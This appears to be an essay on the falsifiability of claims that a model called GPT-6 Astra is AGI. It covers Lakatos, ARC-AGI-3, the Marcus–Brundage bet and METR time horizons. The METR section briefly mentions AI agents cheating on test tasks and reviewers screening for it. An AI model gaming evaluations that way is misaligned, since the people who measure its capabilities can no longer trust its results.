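Popper required scientific claims to be falsifiable because of a logical asymmetry: no number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, but one black swan refutes it. A scientific theory therefore has to rule something out. "No language model will ever win an unfamiliar game without instructions" rules out any such win, but "Language models lack true insight" rules out nothing until someone specifies what a system without true insight can't do.

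The physicist Pierre Duhem and later the philosopher W. V. Quine pointed out that a theory predicts a result only together with auxiliary assumptions, for instance that the telescope works. A failed prediction therefore shows only that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false. *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) explains that people can fend off any refutation by adjusting the auxiliary assumptions. The prediction that Astra will finish a project assumes that the harness keeps its notes, that the instructions are clear and that the budget is large enough. A supporter can blame any of these if Astra fails, and a sceptic can likewise attribute a success to contamination.

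Blaming an auxiliary assumption is sometimes correct. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and proposed an unseen planet. They calculated where it had to be, and in 1846 Johann Galle looked there and found Neptune. *Lakatos, Imre* compares this with the reasoning of Philip Gosse, a nineteenth-century naturalist who believed that God had created the world in 4004 BC. Fossils seemed to show that it was much older, so Gosse proposed that God had created the fossils too. That explanation fits any fossil, so it predicts nothing about which fossils people will find.

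The philosopher Imre Lakatos turned this contrast into a test. In his terms, a research programme has a hard core of ideas that its supporters won't give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they can change when a prediction fails. A change is progressive if it predicts something new and degenerating if it only accommodates the failure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he thought the history of science counts against naive versions of Popper's view, because under them too many scientists would count as irrational for keeping theories that had failed a test.

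Some of the new predictions must also come true. Urbain Le Verrier, who had calculated Neptune's position, tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit by proposing another unseen planet, Vulcan. The proposal was reasonable because astronomers could look for the planet. Nobody found it, and Einstein's theory of gravity later explained the oddity.

Both sides of the AGI dispute have made sound revisions of this kind. OpenAI blamed the harness for GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 13.3 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, which implied that the model would do better with its memory restored, and its score then rose to 38.3 per cent. Researchers who suspected that ERNIE had memorised its benchmarks could predict that it would reproduce test questions missing from its input, and it did.

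None of this applies to definitions, which are neither true nor false. Someone may define AGI as a system that does clerical work as well as an average clerk. No experiment can refute that definition, but one can refute the claim that Astra meets it. The claim becomes untestable if its supporters change the definition whenever Astra falls short, or its opponents change it whenever Astra succeeds.

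### What a changed prediction costs

Suppose the two sides agree before a test that a general reasoner would pass with probability 0.90 and a skilled imitator with probability 0.10, which gives a pass a likelihood ratio of 9. After the system passes, the sceptic says that an imitator could easily have done that, and raises the imitator's probability to 0.80. The ratio falls to 0.90 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.1. A supporter can similarly weaken the evidence from a failure by saying that even a general reasoner would probably have failed. The table shows belief that the system is a general reasoner, starting from even odds.

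| Result | Change made afterwards | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Sceptic raises the imitator's chance of passing from 0.10 to 0.80 | Falls from 9 to 1.1 | 53% instead of 90% |
| Failure | Supporter lowers the general reasoner's chance of passing from 0.90 to 0.20 | Moves from 0.11 to 0.89 | 47% instead of 10% |

The error grows if the sceptic changes the estimate after every pass. Five independent passes would raise belief from 50 per cent to over 99.99 per cent with the original estimates, but only to 64 per cent with the changed ones.

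The new estimate also applies to earlier results. If imitators pass such tests 80 per cent of the time, a failure was never strong evidence that a system is an imitator. It would lower the probability that the system is not an imitator from 50 per cent to 33 per cent, rather than to 10 per cent. A sceptic who adopts the new estimate therefore has to give less weight to the failures of earlier models.

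Changing an estimate is reasonable when new facts about the test emerge. If the questions turn out to have leaked, an imitator's chance of passing that test was higher. But the sceptic should then go back to 0.10 for a test of the same ability whose questions haven't leaked. Asking for that number in writing before the next test is a good way to find out whether the revision was sincere.

### Replies that protect "it is AGI"

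**Lowering the threshold.** Jensen Huang used a modest definition when he said in March 2026 that AGI had been achieved. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, an AI agent would qualify if it built an app that was worth a billion dollars during a short burst of popularity. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. This threshold is low but testable, since anyone can look for the app. In September he announced AGI again without defining it, so evidence against the March claim would not refute the new one. A reader can ask which existing systems fall below a speaker's threshold, and whether the speaker would have chosen it before any system had reached it.

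A new definition of AGI isn't necessarily an evasion, because if it is stated in advance, it can still be used to show that its author was wrong. Shane Legg was predicting that AGI would come soon, not declaring that it had arrived. He wrote that by AGI he meant better than typical human performance on virtually all the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Marcus, in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, calls this "a subtle redefinition that dramatically moves the goal posts", but he also credits Legg with being clear.

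**Excusing failures as unevenness.** In the spring of 2026 Greg Brockman told an interviewer that AGI would arrive within a couple of years and was "still going to be jagged". AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* notes that the business professor Ethan Mollick had already called OpenAI's o3 a "jagged AGI". People's abilities are uneven too, so the excuse is sometimes fair. But if it covers every failure while every success counts as evidence of AGI, no failure can count against the claim. The speaker should have to say which failure would be too serious to excuse. Brockman partly did so when he predicted that AGI would meet a minimum standard on almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. If Astra kept failing at routine tasks of that kind, it would not be AGI in his sense.

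**Merging several systems into one.** The Hornet's *Special Edition*, a newsletter for business leaders, divides AGI into four thresholds. It marks the first, cognitive intelligence, as met, but says AI has a long way to go on the second, acting in the world. For the first, it says that "AI now matches or exceeds human performance, even if unevenly", and gives the Navier–Stokes proof as an example. But an unreleased model found that proof, and Astra only helped to check it. A claim about "AI" in general can combine the best results of every system ever built. Asking which single system achieved all the results exposes this.

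**One reply treats the difficulty of measurement as proof.** *Quacks, Ergo Duck* (Pesce, 2026) argues that "the failure of AI evaluations is itself the proof of the existence of AGI". It reasons that psychologists have struggled to measure human intelligence for 150 years and that AI tests are breaking down for the same reasons, so both kinds of test must be measuring the same thing.

The argument's weak step is "for the same reasons". AI benchmarks also fail because models have memorised the answers or because developers have trained them on close copies of the questions, and either can happen to a narrow system. If the probability that tests break down is 0.95 with AGI and 0.85 without it, the likelihood ratio is only 1.1. The argument also can't be refuted by any result, because a system looks like AGI whether it passes good tests or nobody can test it well. Pesce could fix this by describing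 a pattern of test failures that would show AGI had not arrived.

**Leaving the verdict to hindsight.** Information Age reports that Brockman also said people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to "about this time". Hindsight can settle some questions, such as whether a model transformed the economy. But no result could refute his prediction unless he says what people will have seen by then, and by what date its absence would count against him. Marcus similarly complains that the whole industry has promised for a quarter of a century to solve its problems "next year with a little bit more data".

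### Replies that protect "it is not AGI"

**Saying "just pattern matching" after every success.** Chen and colleagues accuse sceptics of revising their hypothesis after each new success while still predicting imminent failure, and call this a "dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism". Benjamin Todd gives an example in *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*. In January 2020, Marcus published a set of easy problems that GPT-2 couldn't solve and concluded that it was time to consider different approaches. GPT-3 solved most of them two years later. Marcus then listed 15 problems that GPT-3 couldn't solve, and GPT-4 solved most of those within a year.

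Each list was a fair test, and each time the newer model passed most of it. But the results didn't seem to count against the conclusion. Marcus could reply that the particular problems never mattered, because his point was that every model makes silly mistakes of some kind. That claim can also be tested, by timing how long it takes to find 15 new silly mistakes in each new model. If the claim is right, the time should stay about the same. If the search takes ten times longer each year, the mistakes are becoming rarer.

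Lukas Donkers, the first game developer hired for ARC-AGI-3, made a bolder claim in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*. He said that AI systems are all trained "to regurgitate and recombine information", and therefore couldn't learn a truly new game as they played it. He expected that only "a completely new paradigm" would master the games, and that a big company wouldn't do it by spending money and computing power. Astra then came close to a perfect score, after what Axios describes as OpenAI's largest training run. Donkers made a forecast that could be proved wrong, and at least the part about big companies was. Anyone who now says that Astra was also just recombining information should name a game that can't be won that way.

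A reader avoided this risk in a comment posted at The Algorithmic Bridge before Astra's release: "Should GPT reach 100%, it will still be irrelevant." The reader expected developers to prepare their models with large collections of similar games. That suspicion is reasonable, and testers can check it by changing the format of the games, but without such a test the reader is only saying that no score will matter.

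No result can refute a reply that appeals to an understanding with no observable mark. Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that "behavioral similarity alone therefore provides no insight" into whether a model has judgement, corrects its errors or generalises reliably. This is true if it means that a few matching answers prove little, but if it means that no behaviour of any kind could be evidence, then no result could refute the claim that models lack judgement. The way to tell which is meant is to ask what a system with real understanding would do that a system without it would not.

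In their own article, these critics say that current models lack persistent goals, struggle with long tasks and need people to set up and check their work. All of this can be observed. If a future model pursued a goal for a month and caught its own mistakes, the critics would have to change their view or find a new objection.

The **AI effect** is people's tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) credits the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the line "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Taken literally, this means AI can never be achieved, because anything a machine has done no longer counts.

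A machine's success can also show that the old test was bad. *Summits and Goalposts*, an essay by a university teacher, gives the example of CommonSenseQA, a benchmark of everyday facts that seemed to capture something essential about understanding until language models mastered it. The essay also describes a student with friends she knew only online. Thinking about AI companions made her notice that she would expect a human friend who came to her town to suggest meeting, a requirement she had always held but never needed to state.

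The essay uses Lakatos's distinction to separate discoveries like hers from excuses. Critics who add a requirement should be able to explain why it matters, build a test for it and predict how current systems will perform. They should also apply the requirement to people, since a critic who decides after Astra's success that general intelligence requires original science has excluded nearly everyone.

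Quattrociocchi and colleagues respond with an accusation of their own, that Chen and colleagues' argument depends on "redefining what AGI has historically meant". Both accusations could be true, because supporters can weaken their definition while sceptics keep making their tests harder. To fix this, a sceptic whose predictions keep failing has to make new ones and stand by them, whereas a supporter who has weakened the definition only has to state the new one openly, since a weaker claim can still be true.

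Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* makes the same accusation against Marcus. Marcus had helped develop the definition with ten equally weighted domains, but when Huang said that AGI had arrived, Marcus instead used the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage. Forrester thinks several of those tasks require something closer to superintelligence. They may, but Marcus and Brundage agreed on them at the end of 2024, before either that definition or Astra existed, so Marcus didn't raise the threshold in response to a result. He still has two standards to choose from, and he should say which one would make him concede.

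### Did ARC Prize move the goalposts?

ARC Prize used low scores on its games as evidence that AGI did not yet exist. When Astra mastered the games, ARC Prize still declined to call it AGI, which looks like a clear case of moving the goalposts.

| Date | Result at the time | ARC Prize's statement |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 does well on version 1 | "Passing ARC-AGI does not equate to achieving AGI" |
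| March 2026 | Leading models score below 1% on version 3 | The remaining gap is "definitionally a moving target" |
| April 2026 | Still below 1% | "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." |
| September 2026 | Astra scores 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness | "we are not claiming that it is AGI" |

These statements are consistent if passing is necessary for AGI but not sufficient. Similarly, a learner driver can't get a licence without passing the written test, but also has to pass the road test. ARC Prize's president, Gregory Kamradt, told Push to Talk in the spring that "because humans can do these problems and AI cannot, we don't have AGI", and called this a falsifiable claim. Astra's result removed that reason for saying that AGI had not arrived, but it didn't establish that AGI had arrived. Donkers had already said this in the same article, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI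 o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* made the same disclaimer almost two years before Astra.

ARC Prize's slogans are harder to defend. ARC Prize wrote on an early page about *ARC-AGI-3* that "we can declare the arrival of AGI" when a system matches the learning efficiency of humans. In April it wrote, "AGI is here when a system can learn like a human." In September it reported that Astra had "matched and surpassed human parity" on its measure of efficiency. Anyone who believed the slogans could reasonably conclude that AGI had arrived. The technical report on *ARC-AGI-3* more carefully defines AGI as the ability to acquire *any* skill a human can, just as efficiently. Games with fixed rules cover only a few of those skills. So ARC Prize kept to its written definition, but its slogans overstated what the games could show.

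ARC Prize changed the rules twice after launch, both times in the models' favour. In April it replaced the second-best human player with the median one as the standard for each level, which raised scores by about half a percentage point. In September it began reporting results from the Provider Adapter harness, although it had said in its March report that official scores would use no harness. By the original standard, a system beats the benchmark when it matches human efficiency across all the private games. Astra's 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness doesn't meet that standard, but ARC Prize said that Astra "clears this bar".

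A critic could now easily change how efficiency is measured. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey from March, says that what matters is how AI matches humans, not whether it does, and notes that models approaching human scores on version 1 used roughly 20 to 40 times as much effort. The demand for efficiency wasn't new, since Chollet had included it in his definition in 2019. But the designers of version 3 chose to measure efficiency in moves, knowing that they could have used time or computing. In its September post, ARC Prize estimated that the electricity a human brain uses on one game costs about 0.067 cents, while Astra's best run cost 342 dollars per game. A critic who now decides that energy was the real test all along would be changing the standard after seeing the result.

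A deeper worry is how ARC Prize chooses its tests. Chollet and colleagues say that every version should be "easy for humans, hard for AI". By March ARC Prize was planning yearly releases up to version 5, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), so releasing a new version after Astra's success would not be an improvised defence. But when designers look for tasks that models fail, a low score at launch is almost guaranteed, and it shows only that a gap exists, not how large it is. The series could end if the designers can no longer find such tasks, and Kamradt accepts that AI able to do anything a human can would basically be AGI. But nobody has said how long the designers must search without success before ARC Prize concedes.

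ARC Prize's next step could be a real change of standard. It is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI. Most people can't build a better AI system, so a model that failed such a test might still match an ordinary person. ARC Prize could then no longer use a task that humans can do and AI can't as evidence that AGI is absent.

ARC Prize had predicted that models would need more moves than people. When Astra disproved this, ARC Prize said so and proposed instead that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. This revision is progressive in Lakatos's sense because it predicts that models will either fail a new game or play it efficiently, with few slow wins.

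### Whether growing disagreement makes the concept empty

Some critics apply Lakatos's test to AGI as a whole and call it a degenerating research programme. They argue that enthusiasts weakened the definition each time AI systems disappointed. AGI first meant human-level ability in every field, then the ability to do economically valuable work, and finally whatever current models can do. These critics conclude that the definition now only describes the latest product and can't be used to predict anything.

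The history doesn't fit this account neatly. Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition already included replacing people at work, and OpenAI published its charter in 2018, before there was much about language models to be disappointed by. The account also confuses a word with a research programme. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022) explains that a programme is progressive if it keeps producing new predictions and some of them come true. The relevant prediction is that larger networks with more training will solve problems that earlier ones couldn't. In early 2026 critics could point to poor scores on new puzzles, but by November GPT-6.2 was solving nearly all of them. So the research has made successful predictions even though its best-known label has become vaguer.

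The sceptics' programme has also had successes, such as predicting fluent text full of invented facts, but its predictions about unfamiliar games have done badly. It could still recover. *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (2024) explains that Lakatos allowed for a programme to stall and later recover. To do so, this one would need to predict a specific limit that the next models turn out to have.

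AI as Normal Technology raises a different doubt by asking why AGI isn't obvious if it is such a momentous milestone. Nobody had to debate whether the first atomic bomb had exploded. Its answer is that people care about AGI because of its expected effects on the world but have to define it by properties of the system, and the two are only loosely connected. This is a good argument against treating an announcement of AGI as a reason to act, but it doesn't show that the word is meaningless.

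Disagreement may also grow because the target is close. *Summits and Goalposts* quotes the policy researcher Helen Toner, who thinks the term "AGI" was more useful when AGI was far away. In 2006, it distinguished a hypothetical general system from programs that only detected credit card fraud or filtered spam. The best systems now meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has compared the situation to a family driving to Chicago. When they are 500 miles away, they all agree on where they are going and that they haven't arrived. In the suburbs, one of them says they are there while another is still waiting to see the lake, even though Chicago is a real place.

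Hardly anyone thinks a pocket calculator is AGI, and most people in the dispute would call a system AGI if it could learn and do everything a person can. They disagree about systems in between, such as Astra. If the concept were empty, they should disagree about the extreme cases as much as about the borderline ones. This pattern favours the view that the boundary is vague and that current systems are somewhere near it.

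But the road trip analogy shouldn't be used to argue, as Pesce does, that confusion itself proves arrival. Gubrud and Goertzel already meant different things by AGI when no system was close to it. Suburbs can also be very large, so the family's argument about whether they have arrived is little evidence of how far they still have to drive.

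## Restate the claim as capabilities that can be checked

The family driving to Chicago could avoid most of their argument by naming the suburb and the distance to the lake. Similarly, people who disagree about whether Astra is AGI can stop using the term and state what the system does, how often it succeeds and under what conditions.

### Ban the word

In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises only because people disagree about what a word means. He borrows an example from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves so that the tree always stays between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "goes round" means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. People who disagree about whether he goes round the squirrel can settle the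 dispute by separating the two meanings.

Chalmers tests for such disputes by elimination:

1. Ban the disputed word and its synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the two sides still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute. It is part of the dispute if agreeing about the new sentence, either way, would lead reasonable people to agree about the old one.
3. If there is such a sentence, argue about that instead. If there isn't, the dispute was almost certainly verbal.

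Suppose Ruth and Piet can no longer use the words "AGI", "intelligent" or "general". They already agree about what the agent does and what it forgets, so no disagreement remains, and their dispute was verbal. Then a manager asks whether the agent could run a client's account alone for six weeks, and Ruth says yes while Piet says no. By Chalmers's test, this disagreement isn't part of the old dispute, because Piet wouldn't call the agent AGI even if it ran the account well. The manager's question is still a better one to argue about, because a trial could settle it and the client will care about the answer.

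Yudkowsky's *Taboo Your Words* (2008) recommends much the same exercise, and adds that people should describe what they expect to observe and how the thing works inside, without inventing a new word. The exercise can also expose a disagreement between people who seem to agree. Brockman and Huang both say that AGI is here, but Brockman talks about a system that learns from its user and adapts, while Huang in March meant one that could build a billion-dollar app. A system could easily do one and not the other.

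When two sides define a term differently, Chalmers suggests giving each definition its own word. "AGI₁" could stand for the broad and deep ability that Chen and colleagues describe, and "AGI₂" for outperforming people at most paid work. Someone might accept that Astra is AGI₁ and deny that it is AGI₂. The two sides can then ask whether AGI₁ systems will soon become AGI₂ systems, which is a factual question and a much more interesting one than what "AGI" means.

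The method can fail if a word is so basic that no other words can express the disagreement. Chalmers warns that banning such a word can make a real dispute look merely verbal. "AGI" isn't such a word, since people can restate it as tasks and success rates, but "conscious" might be. The book chapter *Chalmers’s Subscript Gambit, the Importance of Topics, and Lack of Control* objects that Chalmers assumes we control what our words mean. A company may announce that it has built AGI₁, but newspapers will print "AGI", and readers will supply their own meaning.

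### The parts of a capability statement

A claim about a bookkeeping agent could replace the label with the following details.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| System and version | Version 3.1 of the agent |
| Harness | Accounting software and a web browser; no human help |
| Kind of task | Matching a month of bank payments to invoices for a firm with fewer than 50 staff |
| Comparison group | Bookkeepers with two years' experience and the same software, who get 85 per cent of months completely right |
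| Success rate | At least 90 per cent of months completely right |
| Cost | Under 20 dollars per month of accounts |
| Date | 1 December 2026 |
| Result that would refute the success rate | 28 or more failures in 200 months of accounts drawn at random |

The version matters because "Astra" alone no longer identifies one system. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI abandoned its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. It has since released GPT-6.2 Astra.

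Human help is easy to leave out of a description of what a model can do. Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that the economist Basil Halperin asked GPT-5.6 to move some old iTunes playlists to Spotify. The model finished the job, but Halperin had to supervise it for three hours. A test that recorded only whether the playlists arrived would count this as a success, even though Halperin might have been quicker alone.

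Praise from customers usually lacks most of these parts. In OpenAI's launch announcement, which Live Science quotes, Niko Grupen of the legal software company Harvey compared Astra's approach to that of "a discerning lawyer" and said that it exposes unsupported assumptions. To check this, a tester would need a set of contracts with known faults, the share of those faults that Astra found, its number of false alarms, and the same figures for lawyers. Grupen may well have such figures, but the quotation doesn't include them.

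### How many trials are enough

Suppose an agent succeeds at 20 tasks out of 20. If its true failure rate is f, the probability of this result is (1 − f)²⁰. Setting that to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that the result still allows at 95 per cent confidence:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.14

So a system with a perfect score on 20 tasks could still fail one task in seven. A single failure among the 20 would raise the limit to about 22 per cent. Lowering the limit to 5 per cent takes 59 successes in a row, and 1 per cent takes 299.

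The same reasoning explains the number 28 in the bookkeeping example. An agent that really gets 90 per cent of months right has a less than 5 per cent chance of failing 28 or more times in 200, so that many failures would be good evidence against the claim. Twelve or fewer would be good evidence for it. Anything from 13 to 27 would leave the question open, and the testers would need more accounts. These figures assume a random sample and independent failures, so testing the agent 200 times on one easy month would show very little.

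### The Marcus–Brundage bet

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the terms of a bet that Marcus and Brundage made on 30 December 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks cover three standards of human ability.

| Standard | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write engaging, accurate obituaries and short biographies; learn almost any new video game within hours |
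| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The best humans | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; convert published proofs into a form that a computer can check |

The list is too demanding to be a concrete version of what a well-educated adult can do, which is how Roytburg presents it. Only six tasks fall below the top standard, so any winner must do at least two of the hardest four. A system could therefore fail and still be as general as an ordinary person.

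The other terms address problems that vague claims leave open. Ten completely separate systems don't count, though developers may adapt a system to a task to some extent. None of the tasks involves robotics. The judges, whom both men must accept, decide whether each task could be done with modest resources, such as a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. A task can therefore count even if nobody has done it. That is fair to AI, but the judges may have to rule on something that hasn't happened, as well as on what "Oscar-calibre" means.

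If Brundage loses, he gives 20,000 dollars to a charity that Marcus chooses, while Marcus risks 2,000. Considering only the money, Brundage needs a 91 per cent chance of winning to break even (20,000 ÷ 22,000). In January 2025, the 54 people who answered the forecasting website Metaculus' question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17 per cent chance. Neither figure accounts for the results of autumn 2026.

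The judges haven't ruled on the bet yet. Marcus (2026), one of the bettors, wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* on 3 September that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the ten tasks. Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 is relevant to the video game task, but ARC-AGI-3's games are turn-based puzzles on a grid, while "almost any new video game" includes fast three-dimensional ones.

The proof task looks closest, since AI systems wrote very large computer-checked proofs that autumn. It originally covered arbitrary published proofs. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, Marcus and Brundage restricted it to papers that build on results already in formal libraries, and defined success as converting 20 papers out of 20. That rule is so strict that a system able to convert 95 per cent of papers would fail it 64 per cent of the time, and one able to convert 99 per cent would fail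 it 18 per cent of the time.

### Metaculus's criteria for general AI

Metaculus also has two older questions about when someone will announce a general AI system. One, about a "weakly general" system, originally required a single system to do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest
- score at least 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that only common sense can interpret
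- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

These criteria are precise, but some are out of date. The Loebner Prize last ran in 2019, so someone has to decide which other test is equivalent. The limit on exams made sense when a developer might train a small system just to pass them. A model trained on much of the internet has probably read far more than ten, so it could fail to qualify even if it can prove new theorems. Any list of criteria written years in advance can become outdated, so it is a good idea to name someone who can interpret it, as Marcus and Brundage did.

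The stronger question requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, score highly on a benchmark of academic knowledge and another of programming, and assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions. The last condition makes the forecast depend partly on progress in robotics, so someone who cites "the Metaculus date for AGI" in an argument about office work is citing a forecast about a different set of abilities.

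### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress without needing a definition of AGI. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. Length here means how long the task takes a person, not how long the model works on it.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. Like ARC Prize's baseline, this leaves out people who fail. The agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the probability of success to the length of the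 task. A simple curve of this kind is:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and b determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 27 hours and b is 1, the agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of 6.75 hours, but it reaches 99 per cent only on tasks of about 16 minutes. An agent with a long horizon can therefore still be unreliable on a day's work.

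*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, is doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. METR needed the harder tasks because its previous set couldn't give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

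A horizon of 27 hours doesn't mean that a model can do any 27-hour job. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR says the human times are like those of a new employee who doesn't know the project. The 50 per cent success rate is also an average over very different tasks, so it doesn't show how often a model would succeed at a particular job. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

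The estimates are also rough. METR (2026) found that leaving out the public tasks cut the horizon of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 by 40 per cent, though most other models' horizons hardly changed. Correcting for errors in the human times might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30 per cent, but METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60 per cent. Even the largest of these corrections would cancel only about five months of growth at the current rate, so they affect the exact figure more than the trend.

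Test conditions can matter far more. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra without letting it write out its reasoning, and estimated that its horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes. That experiment used different tasks, so the figure isn't directly comparable with METR's, but a time horizon tells us little unless the test conditions are reported with it.

Tasks that need judgement are another weak point. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks that METR added in November. When models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results support the suspicion that training on automatically checked tasks doesn't fully carry over to work that can't be checked automatically.

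Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Real research work is messier than METR's tasks, and the tasks that AI completes in it are much shorter than the forecasts imply. Inside OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time also grew far more slowly between June and October than forecast. This is good evidence against using the chart to predict when AI will do a year of someone's job. It doesn't contradict METR's measurements, since METR had already found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

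### When the label itself has effects

Banning a word doesn't help when the word is in a contract. Chalmers mentions a Monty Python sketch in which a man pays five pounds for an argument and complains that he is getting only contradiction. Whether contradiction counts as an "argument" is a verbal question, but the two men have to settle it to know whether the customer got what he paid for.

OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft, one of its main investors, once depended on the term "AGI". Microsoft's licence covered only technology that fell short of AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached it. In December 2024, The Information reported that the two companies had agreed the year before to define AGI as systems that could generate about 100 billion dollars in profit. This definition is easier to check than most, but it measures profit rather than capability. A narrow program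 that predicted share prices could meet it, while a system that could do any job would fail if competition kept its price low.

In October 2025 the companies announced new terms. If OpenAI declared AGI, a panel of independent experts would have to verify it. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run until 2032 and include systems built after AGI, so a declaration could no longer end them early. Verification would still have ended the agreement to share OpenAI's revenue, and could have ended Microsoft's access to confidential research methods before 2030. The announcement didn't define AGI for the panel, so its members could have agreed about everything a system did and still disagreed about whether it was AGI. Brockman said at Astra's launch that the term no longer had consequences under the contract, which implies that the companies had removed these remaining effects by September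 2026.

There is only weak evidence that the label also moves markets. On the first trading day after Huang's post, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15 per cent, while Nvidia's fell 2 per cent, according to Roytburg. One analyst explained this by saying that Astra had put OpenAI back in the lead, which would have been true even if Huang had never mentioned AGI.

Where no contract requires the term "AGI", more specific terms can replace it. Todd prefers to talk about AI that can automate coding, AI research or most remote work. His suggested test for AI research is whether progress would slow more if a company stopped using the AI than if it dismissed all its human researchers. No company will run that experiment in full, but one could withdraw the AI from some randomly chosen projects and the people from others, and compare the results.

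### "GPT-6 Astra is AGI" in five statements

The five statements below replace the claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. They cover learning, depth, reliability, memory and paid work, because the main definitions of AGI differ in which of these they emphasise. All five are about the version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI released in September 2026, working without human help. The scores in the second and third rows come from the AGI Society, which collected OpenAI's results.

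| Statement and threshold | Result that would refute it | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| With the Provider Adapter, it needs no more moves than the median successful player on at least 90% of ARC-AGI-3 levels | A share below 90% on new games of the same kind | Supports: it needed fewer moves on 96% of levels |
| It solves at least 90% of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems | A score below 90% on new problems of the same standard | Supports: 97.6% |
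| It completes at least 90% of the tasks in both OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and AutomationBench | A score below 90% on either | Contradicts: 72.6% and 41.4% |
| With its own notebook, it does at least as well as the median new employee on a six-week office project with corrections along the way | A lower average score than the median employee's over 60 such projects | Open: needs a direct trial |
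| It does better work than the median worker, at no greater cost, in computer-based jobs that account for over half of the wages paid for such jobs in 2025 | Employers who don't know who did the work prefer the worker's in jobs that account for half or more of those wages | Open: needs a fair sample of jobs |

A supporter could object that the third statement's 90 per cent threshold is too strict. Astra would meet a threshold of 70 per cent on OSWorld 2.0 but not on AutomationBench. A better objection is that the statement includes no human comparison. If experienced office workers completed only 40 per cent of AutomationBench, Astra would be unreliable at those tasks and still as good as people. The scores contradict a claim of reliability, but testers would have to give people the same tasks to learn whether the scores also contradict a claim of human-level ability.

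The supported statements are narrower than they may sound. The statement about games applies only to the Provider Adapter and to games with fixed rules. Marcus accepts that Astra is probably a genuine advance but expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. Checking the fourth and fifth statements would test that prediction, so he and Brockman could each write down their predictions now.

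METR's trend gives a rough idea of when models might be able to do the six-week project. Six working weeks are 240 hours, about nine times the longest horizon that Kinniment and colleagues measured. At one doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach 240 hours in about 11 months, and even then they would succeed only half the time. The calculation assumes that office work resembles METR's self-contained tasks. Naam's data suggest that it doesn't, so a trial with real projects would be better evidence than the extrapolation.
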